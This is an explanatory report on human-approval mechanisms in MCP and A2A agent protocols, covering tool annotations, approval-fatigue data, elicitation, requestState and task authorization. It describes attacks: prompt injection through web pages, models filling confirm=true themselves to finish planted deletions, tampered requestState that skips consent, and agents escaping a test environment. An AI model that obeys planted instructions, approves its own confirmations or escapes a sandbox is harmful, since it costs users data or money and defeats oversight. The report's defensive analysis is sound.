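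Remote servers often include the destructive hint on tools where it has no meaning. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the declarations of 98,291 tools from 4,838 remote servers in July 2026. The destructive hint was present on 65.8% of the tools, but 52.8% of all tools carried it while also being marked read-only, which makes the destructive hint meaningless. The hint applied to only 12.9% of all tools, and just 3.1% declared a destructive operation. A single publisher accounted for much of the total, and without it the share of tools that combined the two hints falls to 26.0%.

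Yao and colleagues compared the labels with what the tools do, which none of these three counts did, using a sample of 1,000 code repositories from the registry. Two language models read the code of 366 tools, a third settled their disagreements, and the researchers judged 269 of the tools to be destructive. Two people then checked 60 of the 366. They agreed with the models on how 58 of the 60 handled confirmation, but thought a few of the supposedly destructive actions were harmless or reversible.

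The researchers estimate that 5.4% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own and are labeled as safe. The figure rises to at least 10.6% when it includes the many destructive tools their automated search missed. Missing labels are far more common than false ones but less dangerous under MCP's defaults, because a host that applies the defaults will ask the user to confirm when a label is missing, but not when a false label marks the tool as safe.

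So far, few hosts apply the defaults. In 39 of the 41 hosts that Yao and colleagues traced, marking a tool as destructive made no difference; some showed a confirmation prompt either way, and the rest never showed one. The MCP maintainers' post, however, describes driving confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations. VS Code's exemption for read-only tools fits that description, though it only removes prompts.

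Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every host asked for approval unless a tool's annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive. They paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications. At present, the call would run without enforced approval in 60.7% of the pairs, or 47.5% if the count includes seven closed-source products, such as Claude Code and Cursor, based on their documentation. Under the stricter rule, the share would fall to 5.4%.

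The stricter rule would also trigger many more prompts about harmless actions. Among tools that the automated search flagged but the researchers judged non-destructive, the share of pairs that trigger a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These figures count combinations of software and give rarely used tools the same weight as popular ones, so they don't predict how many prompts a typical user would see in a day. The increase does suggest that harmless tools would need better labels for users to tolerate the stricter rule.

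### Approval rates and approval fatigue

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it gave a figure of 97%. The company sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the prompts because there are so many.

A high approval rate doesn't establish that by itself, because a careful user will approve nearly all the proposed commands if nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which at least shows they are willing to say no. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a single command, since it may rest on a misunderstanding of what the user wants.

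As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Many of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of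 the same commands.

This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue among the figures here, though it comes from a company that used the result to justify changing its own product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may also have differed from the others in ways besides tiredness. Still, even early in a session, testers let through about five in six dangerous commands, which is hard to explain by fatigue alone. Some may not have understood the commands, in which case clearer prompts would help more than fewer prompts.

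Experienced users seem to supervise differently. The Decoder, reporting on a study Anthropic published in February 2026, writes that new users of Claude Code automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, that share exceeds 40% among people who have used it for around 750 sessions. The same people interrupt the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

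One plausible explanation is that they have stopped checking each step in advance and intervene when they see the work going wrong. That is reasonable for a coding agent whose edits the user can watch and reverse. It works badly for a payment, because the money has gone by the time the user sees a mistake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers rely on.

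### Richer annotations and their limits

If people can give proper attention to only a few prompts, a host needs to choose those prompts well, but the four hints give it little information for doing so. The best argument for adding more hints is that a tool's risk depends on which other tools are available. The maintainers' post cites what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A tool that searches email is fairly safe on its own. Once the agent can also read web pages and send messages, an attacker could use a web page to instruct it to find private emails and forward them.

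Annotations for each of these abilities would let a host detect the combination. The host could let the agent search email freely until the agent reads an outside web page, and from then on ask the user before the agent sends anything. The user would get fewer prompts, and they would come when the danger is greatest. In March 2026, the maintainers listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features. GitHub and OpenAI jointly wrote the one on trust and sensitivity after running into gaps in their own use of MCP.

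The maintainers reply that no hint can guarantee anything. A server that gives false hints about deleting files can do the same about sending data, and new annotations would give it more ways to mislead. They advise using hints to decide what to ask and show, and relying on sandboxes and network controls to prevent actions that must not happen. A tool that can't reach the internet can't send a file there, whatever its label. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, a 2026 study of tools whose code does not match their descriptions, similarly recommends isolating tools whose behavior is uncertain or risky.

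The two positions are compatible, since a host can use hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation and a sandbox to limit the damage when a hint is false. But isolation is not enough for a payment tool, which has to reach the bank to work. A network rule that allows the connection can't distinguish a genuine invoice from a fake one. Tools like this need a control on the action itself, such as a spending limit at the bank or an approval that the model cannot give.

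Some servers try to provide that approval by requiring an extra input, such as `confirm=true`, before they delete anything. In tests by Yao and colleagues, this did little good because the models filled in the input themselves. Even when the planted instruction didn't mention the input, models set it and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts.

Yao and colleagues suggest that MCP let a host declare that it obtains human approval. A server could then refuse dangerous calls from hosts that don't declare this, and avoid asking the user again when they have already answered. The server would have to trust the host's declaration, much as hosts now have to decide whether to trust a server's annotations.

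## MCP elicitation: a server asks the user a question

Elicitation lets a server ask the user for something it needs, such as a missing detail or consent to a deletion. The host shows the user the server's question, whereas a confirmation prompt is a question from the host itself. The answer returns in its own field, separate from the tool inputs that the model writes, so a model can't give consent by filling in `confirm=true` unless the host lets software answer for the user.

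### Three revisions in thirteen months

MCP added elicitation in its revision of 18 June 2025. Servers could only send forms. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025), the specification page for that revision, barred them from requesting "sensitive information" but did not define the term. A server that needed a password had to get it some other way.

The 25 November 2025 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) added URL mode, in which the server sends the user to a web page. It also defined sensitive information as secrets and credentials that grant access or authorize transactions, so a form may ask for a name or an email address. Several recommendations for clients, such as showing which server is making the request, became requirements.

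The revision of 28 July 2026 kept both modes but changed how a question reaches the client. Previously, the server sent a request in the middle of a tool call and kept a connection open until the answer arrived. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change, a user might take days or months to answer, or might never answer. Large services also run many copies of a server, and the answer had to reach the copy that sent the question. Adoption was "very low or blocked" for many remote servers, according to the same proposal.

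Supabase, a database company, had wanted to offer elicitation for some time but couldn't easily, because its server keeps no record between requests. Its head of product said in the Model Context Protocol release post that its tools can now ask the user to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

| | June 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes | Form | Form and URL | Form and URL |
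| How a question arrives | As a separate request from the server | As a separate request from the server | As the result of the client's own call |
| Passwords and payment credentials | Not allowed | URL mode only | URL mode only |
| Showing which server is asking | Recommended | Required | Required |
| How the client learns that the user has finished on a web page | No URL mode | Optional notification from the server | By repeating the call |

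### What a form can ask

A form request contains a message that explains why the server needs the information, and a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields. A field can hold text, a number, a yes-or-no value, or one or more choices from a list. The server can set limits, such as a maximum amount, and ask for a format, such as a date.

The schema must be flat, so a field cannot contain other fields. This makes it easier for a host to display a form from any server, but an invoice with twelve line items doesn't fit naturally into a flat form. The server can list the items in the message, where the user can read but not edit them.

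Forms let users amend a proposal as well as accept it. If the payment server sends a number field prefilled with 4,200, the user can change it to 4,000, and the corrected amount goes to the system that will make the payment.

The specification recommends that clients fill in any default values the server supplies. Defaults save typing, but they also let the server choose the answer in advance. The specification doesn't forbid a server from making a "Confirm payment" box ticked by default, in which case a user who presses Submit without reading confirms the payment.

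### Accept, decline and cancel

The client reports one of three actions for each question. *Accept* means the user submitted the form, and *decline* means the user explicitly refused, for example by pressing "Reject". *Cancel* means the user dismissed the question without choosing, for example by closing the window. The specification suggests that servers offer an alternative after a decline and ask again later after a cancel.

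A server can therefore distinguish a refusal from a closed window, but a closed window is harder to distinguish from a technical fault because the official MCP page on elicitation also lists a browser that failed to load under `cancel`.

An accept response means the user submitted the form, but the submitted answer can still be a refusal. If a form has a yes-or-no field, the user can set it to "no" and press Submit, and the server receives an accept with the value `false`. A server that checks only the action, and not the value, would go ahead with something the user had refused.

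### "Delete 3 files?" step by step

Since July 2026, MCP has used a pattern called multi round-trip requests to deliver these questions. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the model decides to call a tool that deletes files. The client sends the call:

```json
{
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_files",
    "arguments": { "files": ["a", "b", "c"] }
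  }
}
```

The server deletes nothing yet. It ends the call with a result of type `input_required`, which contains the question:

```json
{
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "requestState": "(protected string)",
    "inputRequests": {
      "ask_user": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "message": "Delete 3 files?",
          "mode": "form",
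          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "required": ["delete"],
            "properties": {
              "delete": { "type": "boolean", "title": "Delete them" }
            }
          }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The host shows the form, and the user ticks the box and submits it. The client then sends the original call again under a new `id`, along with the answer and an exact copy of `requestState`:

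```json
{
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_files",
    "arguments": { "files": ["a", "b", "c"] },
    "inputResponses": {
      "ask_user": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "delete": true }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "(protected string)"
  }
}
```

The server reads the answer, deletes the files and returns an ordinary result of type `complete`. (The messages above leave out the protocol version and other details that accompany every request.)

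If the user never answers, the client doesn't repeat the call, and the files stay where they are because the first call ended without deleting anything. If the user refuses, the client can repeat the call with a decline, but Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* warns servers not to assume that clients will repeat a call, so the server may not receive the refusal.

One result can include several questions, and the server can ask more after each repeat. Körbächer (2026) notes in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, that nothing in the protocol stops a server from asking forever, and advises developers to limit the number of rounds. The June 2025 specification recommended that clients limit how often servers could ask, but the current elicitation page omits that advice.

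### Why the server can't trust its own requestState

A server can write whatever it will need later into `requestState`, a string that the client must return unchanged and must not interpret. The server then doesn't have to keep any record of the first call, and any copy of the server can finish the work. But a malicious or compromised client could edit the string, so the specification requires servers to treat it as input from an attacker.

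In Körbächer's example, the string records that the server is at step 1 and is about to delete files a, b and c. The client changes the step to 2 and replaces the files with `/etc/passwd`, a system file. The server resumes at step 2, which is meant to run only after the user has agreed, and deletes `/etc/passwd` without having asked the user.

The announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes an example that would be open to this attack. Its "Delete 3 files?" request has a `requestState` in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and it decodes to a step number and three file names. The example is only meant to illustrate the message format, but a developer who copied it into a real server would let any client skip the question.

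If the string affects authorization, access to data or what the server does next, the server must protect it against changes. One way is to add a code computed with a secret key and reject any string whose code doesn't match. This prevents editing, but a client could still reuse a genuine string in the wrong place. The specification recommends that the protected part also include three more items, which the server checks when the string comes back.

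| The string is bound to | What the server can then reject |
|---|---|
| The user | A string that the server issued to someone else |
| An expiry time | An old string, sent after the situation may have changed |
| The original request | Approval to delete a, b and c, attached to a call that deletes d |

These three checks don't prevent the same user from sending the same request twice before the string expires. Repeating a deletion does no harm, but repeating a payment could pay the supplier twice. A server that must act only once has to keep its own record of which strings it has already used, rather than rely on `requestState` alone.

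The checks also don't cover the user's answer. The client writes the `inputResponses` field itself, so a server can verify that it asked the question but not that a person answered it.

### Questions only during a client's request

A server may now ask a question only while it is handling a client's request to call a tool, read a resource or get a prompt template. Earlier versions of MCP recommended this. In *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026), the protocol's Transports Working Group proposed making it mandatory.

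Under this rule, a server that the user installed months ago and no longer uses can't suddenly ask them to log in. Model Context Protocol explains that every question is connected to something the user or their agent started, so it arrives while that work is going on.

The user may still not see how the question relates to their request. Someone who asked an agent to tidy a folder did not choose the deletion tool and may not know which server provides it. The host could show which call led to the question, but the specification doesn't require this.

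The rule also prevents some useful questions. If a bank rejects a payment the next day, the payment server can't ask the user for another account number until the client contacts it again. MCP's Tasks extension has its own way to request input for work that continues after the first call.

### URL mode and what accepting a link means

Suppose the payment server needs the user to log in to a bank before it can pay an invoice. The server returns an `input_required` result with a message and a web address, because the specification doesn't allow it to ask for the password in a form. The host shows the address and asks whether to open it. If the user agrees, the host opens the page in a browser and reports "accept" to the server. The user then logs in on the page, so the password never passes through the host or the language model.

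In URL mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page. The user may still close the page, fail to log in or decide not to pay. A host that shows "Payment approved" as soon as the user accepts could be reporting a payment that never happens.

In the November 2025 revision, a server could notify the client when the user had finished, using an identifier to show which request it meant. The July revision removed both the notification and the identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the notification no longer fits the protocol because the client now learns the outcome by repeating its original request. The server then checks whether the user has finished and either returns the final result or asks again.

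The client may be unable to detect when to repeat the call, because it has no access to what happens on the page. The specification recommends that hosts give users a way to retry or cancel. Without one, a user could finish the payment, return to the chat and find the agent still waiting.

URL mode also leaves the host with less information about what the user approved. The host must open the page in a way that prevents both the host and the model from reading it. This protects the password but hides the amount and payee. Unless the server includes them in its final result, the host's record shows only that the user opened a link.

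### When another person completes the link

Servers can also use URL mode to connect a user's account at another company, through a standard called OAuth. The user logs in at that company and allows the MCP server to use the account, without giving the server the password. The specification describes how someone could misuse such a link to gain access to another person's account:

1. Alice uses an honest MCP server and starts connecting an outside account, such as online file storage.
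2. The server creates a link, and Alice's host shows it to her.
3. Alice doesn't open the link. She tricks Bob, who uses the same server, into opening it.
4. Bob logs in to his own storage account and grants access, thinking that he is connecting it for himself.
5. The server assumes that Alice completed the process and saves the access to Bob's account under her name.

Alice can now reach Bob's files through the server. Showing Bob the web address would not have protected him, because the sites are genuine and the link came from Alice instead of his own host.

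To prevent this, the server has to verify that the person who completes the process is the one who started it. In the specification's example, the link first opens a page on the MCP server's own site. The page uses the browser's session cookie to check whether the logged-in user is the one who triggered the request, and continues to the storage company only if they match. Bob's browser identifies him as Bob, so the process stops.

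The link also must not log in whoever opens it, because anyone who obtained it could then impersonate the user. Some servers have no website and can't read a session cookie, so they must identify the user another way. The specification leaves the method to them.

### What the host must show

The specification sets minimum requirements for displaying a question, along with several recommendations.

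| | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Every question | Show which server is asking, and provide clear ways to decline and cancel | Make clear what the server wants and why |
| Forms | Let the user review and change the answers before sending them | Fill in defaults, and check the answers against the schema |
| Web pages | Show the full address, get consent before opening it, and don't load it in advance | Highlight the domain, and warn about suspicious addresses |

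The host's developer decides everything else about the display, including whether a question appears in a window, in the chat or as a line in a terminal, and which name identifies the server. That name could be one the user chose or one the server reports for itself, and a dishonest server could report a well-known company's name.

MCP requires every request to include a message, but only recommends that the host make the reason for the question clear. Even if the host shows the message, a user who sees only "Delete 3 files?", the server's name and a box to tick can't tell which files are meant, and so has no way to judge the answer. The host already has the file names from the original call, so its developer could list them next to the question. The server's developer could also put them in the message.

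### Which clients support elicitation

modelcontextprotocol.info's *MCP Clients*, an unofficial guide, compares the documentation of five clients. Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code all state that they support elicitation. The pages for Zed, a code editor, and Google's Gemini CLI don't mention it, which doesn't prove that they lack it. Only Claude Code's documentation names the July 2026 revision.

A product can support elicitation without supporting the newer message format. On 28 July, Anthropic announced a rollout of the new revision across its Claude products, but in August a comparison by Zuplo still listed the connectors in claude.ai, Claude Desktop and the mobile app as using the older protocol. The TypeScript development kit doesn't use the new revision by default, so developers have to opt in, according to the kit's beta guide, Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision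 2026-07-28*.

For now, a server must handle both formats to question users of both older and newer clients. It must also check which modes each client supports, because it may not send a question in any other mode. A client that declares support for elicitation without naming a mode supports only forms, so a payment server could ask that client's user to confirm an amount but not to enter a bank login.

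A server also needs a plan for clients that can't ask the user. Körbächer recommends that the server refuse a destructive operation that requires confirmation. This makes the tool less useful in those clients, but it is safer than deleting the files without confirmation.

### How the Agent Client Protocol's version differs

The Agent Client Protocol finalized its own form of elicitation on 22 July 2026. It uses the same two modes and three answers as MCP, so an editor can reuse much of the same interface. The main technical difference is that the connection between agent and editor stays open, so the agent can send a question directly and wait for the answer without the editor having to repeat an earlier request.

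Because of this, the protocol kept the identifier and completion notification that MCP removed, so an agent can notify the editor when the user has finished on a web page. Version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol also has a `requires_action` state, which an agent should report when its work can't continue without the user. If the user agrees to open a web page but still has to finish something there, the state remains `requires_action`. An editor can display this state to show the user that the work is still waiting.

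Version 2 also separates technical failures from the user's choices more clearly. An editor that can't display a form should return an error, because a decline or a cancel would report a choice that the user never made. An agent must treat any answer it doesn't recognize as a cancel.

Stopping the agent's work doesn't automatically withdraw its questions. The agent should cancel each question that is no longer relevant and should not restart the stopped work if a late answer arrives. A bank page that is already open may stay open, and stopping the agent doesn't reverse a payment the user has made there.

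In MCP, an empty `elicitation` entry in a client's list of capabilities means that the client supports forms, but in the Agent Client Protocol it means that the client supports neither mode. If an agent passing on questions from an MCP server copied the editor's empty entry unchanged, the server could send a form that the editor can't show. The Agent Client Protocol therefore requires agents to translate the entry.

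The two protocols also differ in how they handle permission requests. The Agent Client Protocol proposal recommends keeping these separate from elicitation, because allowing an action is a security decision and stating a preference is not. Separate messages let an editor give permission requests a recognizable appearance and apply different rules to them. An MCP server uses elicitation for both permission requests and questions about preferences, and Cloudflare, which hosts MCP servers, promotes it as a way to get approvals.

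Using one message type is simpler for server developers, but it gives the host less information about each request. "Delete 3 files?" and "What is your GitHub username?" reach the host as the same kind of request. To fill in usernames automatically but leave deletions to the user, the host has to distinguish the two by the text and fields of each form.

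## A2A: tasks that stop for input or authorization

A2A separates two kinds of request that MCP elicitation combines. A remote agent pauses its task as *input-required* when it lacks information and as *auth-required* when it lacks permission. Either way, the client learns which task has stopped and can reply on that task. The remote agent mostly decides what else the request contains.

### What a task contains

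Under the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client starts by sending a message. The remote agent either replies with a message, which suits a quick answer, or creates a task. The agent always generates the task's identifier. A second identifier, the context ID, groups the task with other tasks and messages from the same conversation.

A task has a status, which contains its current state and, optionally, a message and a timestamp. It can also have a history of earlier messages and a set of artifacts, which are the outputs of the work, such as a report or a payment receipt. Messages and artifacts are made up of parts, and each part holds text, the contents of a file, a link or structured data.

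Agents should deliver results as artifacts and keep messages for instructions, questions and progress reports. The agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and clients must not rely on messages to deliver critical information, so anything important is safer in an artifact. An approval question and its answer are normally sent as messages, so a company that may have to prove what its employee agreed to should keep its own copy or get the other vendor to promise to keep one.

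One conversation can have several tasks running at once. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task* describes a trip to Helsinki with separate tasks for the flight, the hotel, a snowmobile ride and a spa visit. If the hotel and snowmobile tasks both pause with a question and the user types "yes", the client has to work out which task the answer belongs to.

### The states of a task

| Group | State | Meaning |
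|---|---|---|
| Working | Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task |
| Working | Working | The agent is processing it |
| Paused | Input-required | The agent needs more input |
| Paused | Auth-required | The agent needs authorization |
| Final | Completed | The work finished successfully |
| Final | Failed | The work ended in an error |
| Final | Canceled | The task ended early because of a cancellation |
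| Final | Rejected | The agent decided not to do the work |

There is also a ninth value, *unspecified*, for a task whose state is unknown.

A task in a final state can't restart. If the user wants a change, the client starts a new task in the same context and can refer to the old one. A paused task still accepts messages, so the client can send the user's answer to that same task.

The *rejected* state can be confusing because it records the remote agent's decision, not the user's. A2A has no state for a user's refusal. If the user refuses a payment, the agent might end the task as rejected, canceled or even completed, or it might ask again. In WS-HumanTask, by contrast, the designer could define "Reject" as an outcome.

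### One question and its answer

In the specification's example, a client asks an agent to book a flight, the agent asks for the departure and destination cities, and the client sends them. Here is the same exchange for the invoice that vendor A's assistant passes to vendor B's procurement agent.

The assistant first sends a message asking the agent to pay the invoice. The message has no task identifier because no task exists yet. The procurement agent creates a task, begins work and finds that the invoice doesn't match the original order. It pauses the task and returns it:

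```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-81",
    "contextId": "ctx-7",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "msg-2",
        "taskId": "task-81",
        "contextId": "ctx-7",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [
          { "text": "The invoice is for €4,200, but the order was for €4,000. Which amount should I pay?" }
        ]
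      }
    }
  }
}
```

By default, the assistant's original call stays open until the task pauses or ends, so the question arrives as the reply. For longer jobs, the assistant can ask for an immediate reply and follow the task by other means.

The assistant shows the question to the user, who chooses €4,000. The assistant then sends a new message with the text "Pay €4,000" and the identifier `task-81`. The procurement agent matches the answer to the paused task and resumes work, though it may pause again with another question. If the work succeeds, the task ends as completed, with a receipt as an artifact.

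The task identifier marks the assistant's message as an answer to the paused task. If the assistant sends the same text with only the context identifier, the agent can treat it as the start of a new task in the same conversation. The first task then stays paused, and the new one begins with an instruction to pay €4,000 and no clear record of what the payment is for. If the message's task and context identifiers don't belong together, the agent must reject it.

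### How much of the question is structured

In the JSON above, software can reliably interpret the identifiers, the state and the label showing which side sent the message, but not the two amounts, which appear only in a sentence.

| What the client may want to know | How A2A carries it | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Which task has stopped | Task identifier | Yes |
| Whether it needs input or authorization | State | Yes |
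| When it stopped | Timestamp | No |
| What the agent is asking | Message, in text or another form | Only for authorization, with exceptions |
| What the agent will do next, with the amount and payee | No dedicated field | No |
| Which answers are possible | No dedicated field | No |
| When the answer is due | No dedicated field | No |
| Who should answer | No dedicated field | No |

The status message is optional in the data model, so a task can become input-required without a question attached. For auth-required, however, the agent must explain what authorization it needs, unless the two sides have arranged to exchange the details another way.

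A remote agent can put the amount, the payee and a list of possible answers into a structured data part. That part can hold any JSON value, but A2A doesn't define a form the way MCP elicitation does. Vendor A can turn the data into an amount field and two buttons only if it already knows vendor B's format. *Structured Data Schema Interaction* (Zhou and Peng, 2026) proposes a way for agents to agree on such formats. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards.

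A2A defines the answer just as loosely. MCP distinguishes accept, decline and cancel, but an A2A reply is another message that the remote agent has to interpret. "No" is easy to interpret, but "Not until I've spoken to the supplier" could mean wait, cancel or ask again tomorrow, and vendor B's agent may use a language model to choose between them.

### Can the client tell whether a person is needed?

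In the A2A Project's own guide, a task can be *input-required* even when the client's software can answer the agent's question. For example, if a client asks an agent to modify an earlier image without making clear which version it means, the agent can pause and ask. The client is supposed to keep track of the versions, so it can reply without involving anyone. The state's name suggests that a person has to answer, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the version 1 data model, describes it as the state in which an agent needs "additional user input".

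The client receives that question and "Should I pay €4,200?" with the task in the same state. None of the fields in Google Cloud's reference indicates whether a person has to decide. A client can show its user every question, which is safe but means more prompts. It can instead have a model read the text and judge, but the model will sometimes be wrong. Two vendors can also agree on an extra field, but it won't help when either works with a third.

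The client can also miss a clarifying question that the agent asks before creating a task, because the question arrives as an ordinary message with no state to mark it. A client that checks only for paused tasks would treat the question as the final answer.

A person may be involved even while a task is *working*. The specification allows agents to get authorization by contacting a human directly and describes *auth-required* as a fallback. Vendor B's agent could be waiting for one of vendor B's managers while vendor A's user sees a task that appears to be progressing. The user might wait for hours without knowing whom to call.

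### Auth-required and the chain of paused tasks

The auth-required state predates version 1.0. The A2A Project's specification from May 2025 used it for an agent that needed credentials for another system, though AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, and an Agentic AI Foundation migration guide both date the state to version 1.0. The version 1.0 text gives the examples of an agent that needs an access token and one that needs human approval before a destructive action. It uses *credential* for whatever represents the approved authorization, so the word can cover a manager's approval as well as a token.

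A client that receives such a request can fulfill it, contact a person or another service, or reply to negotiate, correct or reject it. If the client is itself an agent working for someone else, it can also pause its own task and pass the request up. Suppose vendor B's procurement agent has delegated the payment to a treasury agent at another company, also over A2A:

1. The treasury agent needs approval to release €4,000. It pauses its task as auth-required and explains why.
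2. The procurement agent can't give that approval. It pauses its own task in the same way, with an explanation for vendor A.
3. Vendor A's assistant shows the request to the user.
4. The user approves on a web page that the treasury company provides for this purpose.
5. The treasury agent receives the approval and continues.

By default, the credential must travel outside A2A, as in step 4, so that it goes directly to the agent that needs it without passing through the agents in between. Two sides can agree to send credentials in A2A messages instead, but every agent along the chain could then read them. The A2A Project recommends encrypting such credentials and making them usable only by the agent that requested them.

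With the direct route, the treasury agent may continue as soon as it has the approval, without notifying the agents that passed the request along. Unless vendor A and vendor B keep checking their tasks, the user's screen can still show a request for approval after the money has been sent.

The request can change before it reaches the user. The procurement agent should write its own explanation, and A2A doesn't require it to keep the original wording or name the treasury agent. The procurement agent also doesn't have to involve the user, because a client may resolve the request itself.

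### What the permission covers

Suppose the user approves the €4,000 payment and the bank rejects the first attempt. Does the approval cover a second attempt the next day? Does it cover a transfer fee, or the rest of the invoice if the supplier disputes the lower amount? How can the user withdraw the approval?

A2A version 1.0 leaves authorization rules to each agent's developer. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a newer passage in the working draft explicitly leaves the scope, format, validity and revocation of whatever the agent obtains undefined. The agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an A2A extension has to define them.

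Under the draft, agents also must not treat a task's move to auth-required as authorization for anything, or assume that a credential obtained in that state covers later messages on the same task, unless the developer, the issuer or an extension has established that it does. These limits are useful, but the passage isn't part of the 1.0 release that products now implement. For example, MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list version 1.0.0 for both the August upgrade of its integration software and the release after it.

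A2A has a request to cancel a task but no message to withdraw a permission, which is the most serious omission for the user. To withdraw one, the user would have to find out who issued the credential and whether that company offers a way to revoke it.

### AGNTCY's proposal

AGNTCY proposes to fill the gap with permissions limited to a single task and an identity that other companies can verify. The proposal promotes AGNTCY's own system, which would supply much of what AGNTCY says is missing.

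Each agent would have an identifier, linked to its public keys, and a signed "badge" containing its Agent Card. Another company could check the signature to confirm who published the agent, but would still have to decide whether to trust that publisher.

AGNTCY's existing software also lets administrators choose which tools an agent may call and mark some of them "Needs Approval". When an agent calls a marked tool, the software stops the call and sends a notification to a person's registered device. The notification shows the calling agent, the agent or server it is calling and the tool. The software checks these rules at every call, so an administrator can tighten one without waiting for an old access token to expire. But the rules give an agent the same authority whatever job it is doing, which AGNTCY calls standing authority.

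The proposed addition is an authorization object for one task. It would name the agent, the task, the permitted action and the resource, limit further delegation and expire quickly. In AGNTCY's example, an on-call engineer asks an orchestrator agent to find out why a shop's checkout is slow and fix the problem if that is safe:

1. The orchestrator verifies a specialist agent's identity and delegates the investigation. In the proposed version, it also declares which actions and resources it expects the work to involve.
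2. The specialist reads logs, which the rules allow, and concludes that restarting the payment service would help.
3. The restart needs approval, so the specialist pauses its task as auth-required. The orchestrator does the same.
4. The engineer sees the proposed restart alongside the original request and approves it.
5. An issuer creates an authorization that covers restarting that one service for that one task.
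6. The tool server checks the authorization and performs the restart. The authorization ends with the task.

The declaration in the first step addresses another weakness of A2A. An MCP call names its tool, but an A2A message doesn't name the skill the client wants to use, so a rule has nothing to match until the specialist calls a tool. The declaration may only narrow what the orchestrator is already allowed to do, because otherwise an agent could gain permissions just by declaring them.

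AGNTCY acknowledges that three pieces don't exist yet: the declaration, the link between its approval rule and A2A's paused state, and the authorization object. The link may be harder to build than it looks, because AGNTCY currently waits only a short time for approval, while an A2A task can stay paused while someone is away on holiday. The authorization also can't enforce the condition "if that is safe", because a tool server can check the name of a service but not the purpose of a restart, so the engineer has to judge whether it is safe.

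AGNTCY opens its case with OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation, in which agents broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. This is a weak example for the proposal because a narrower permission restrains an agent only at systems that check it, and by AGNTCY's own account the agents escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw. The invoice is a better example because the agent uses the proper route, and the question is how far an approval extends.

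Others have identified similar gaps. *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026), an Internet-Draft, warns that agents authorized one by one can together hold more authority than intended for the task. *AAP* (2026), another draft, proposes short-lived permissions and a way to spread revocations between organizations. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) would use signed credentials issued by third parties, and the A2A project itself hosts an experimental extension, *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026). AGNTCY has an interest in its diagnosis, but these proposals support it. Nothing yet favors AGNTCY's solution over the others. If vendors adopt different solutions, an agent using one may not recognize an approval issued under another.

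### Opaque execution

A person who receives one of these requests will usually want to know why the agent is asking. A2A doesn't require the agent to explain much, because its principle of opaque execution lets remote agents keep their internal workings hidden from clients.

A2A does not require agents to expose their plans, and many companies would probably refuse to connect their agents if it did. Because vendor A's software does not depend on how vendor B's agent works, vendor B can replace its language model or rebuild the agent without breaking that software. Vendor B can also keep its supplier terms and fraud checks secret from a customer that may buy from its competitors.

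The person who has to approve a request may not be able to tell what the agent based it on. If the request reads "Approve €4,000 to Harlow Ltd", the user can't see whether the agent compared the account number with earlier payments or took it from an email that arrived this morning. An agent that has been deceived can send the same request as one that checked carefully. The user can reply on the task to ask for more detail, but the answer comes from the agent whose judgment is in doubt.

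Much of this drawback is avoidable, because the user needs to know the payee, the account, the amount, and whether any of these has changed since the last payment, but not the agent's reasoning or its fraud rules. Opaque execution lets an agent disclose those payment details. Vendor B could attach a draft payment order as an artifact, and if vendor A used the default blocking call, the reply reporting the pause would have to include it. A2A could require agents to describe the proposed action without requiring them to explain how they chose it, but at present the user gets a description only if vendor B provides one.

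### How a paused task reaches someone in practice

A2A doesn't cover how the client program passes the request to the person. In AG2, a framework for building agents, the developer supplies a function for this called `hitl_hook` ("hitl" is short for "human in the loop"). According to AG2's *Advanced* guide, when a remote agent pauses for input, the AG2 client calls the function, sends back the result and continues the same turn. The client can do this several times before the remote agent finishes.

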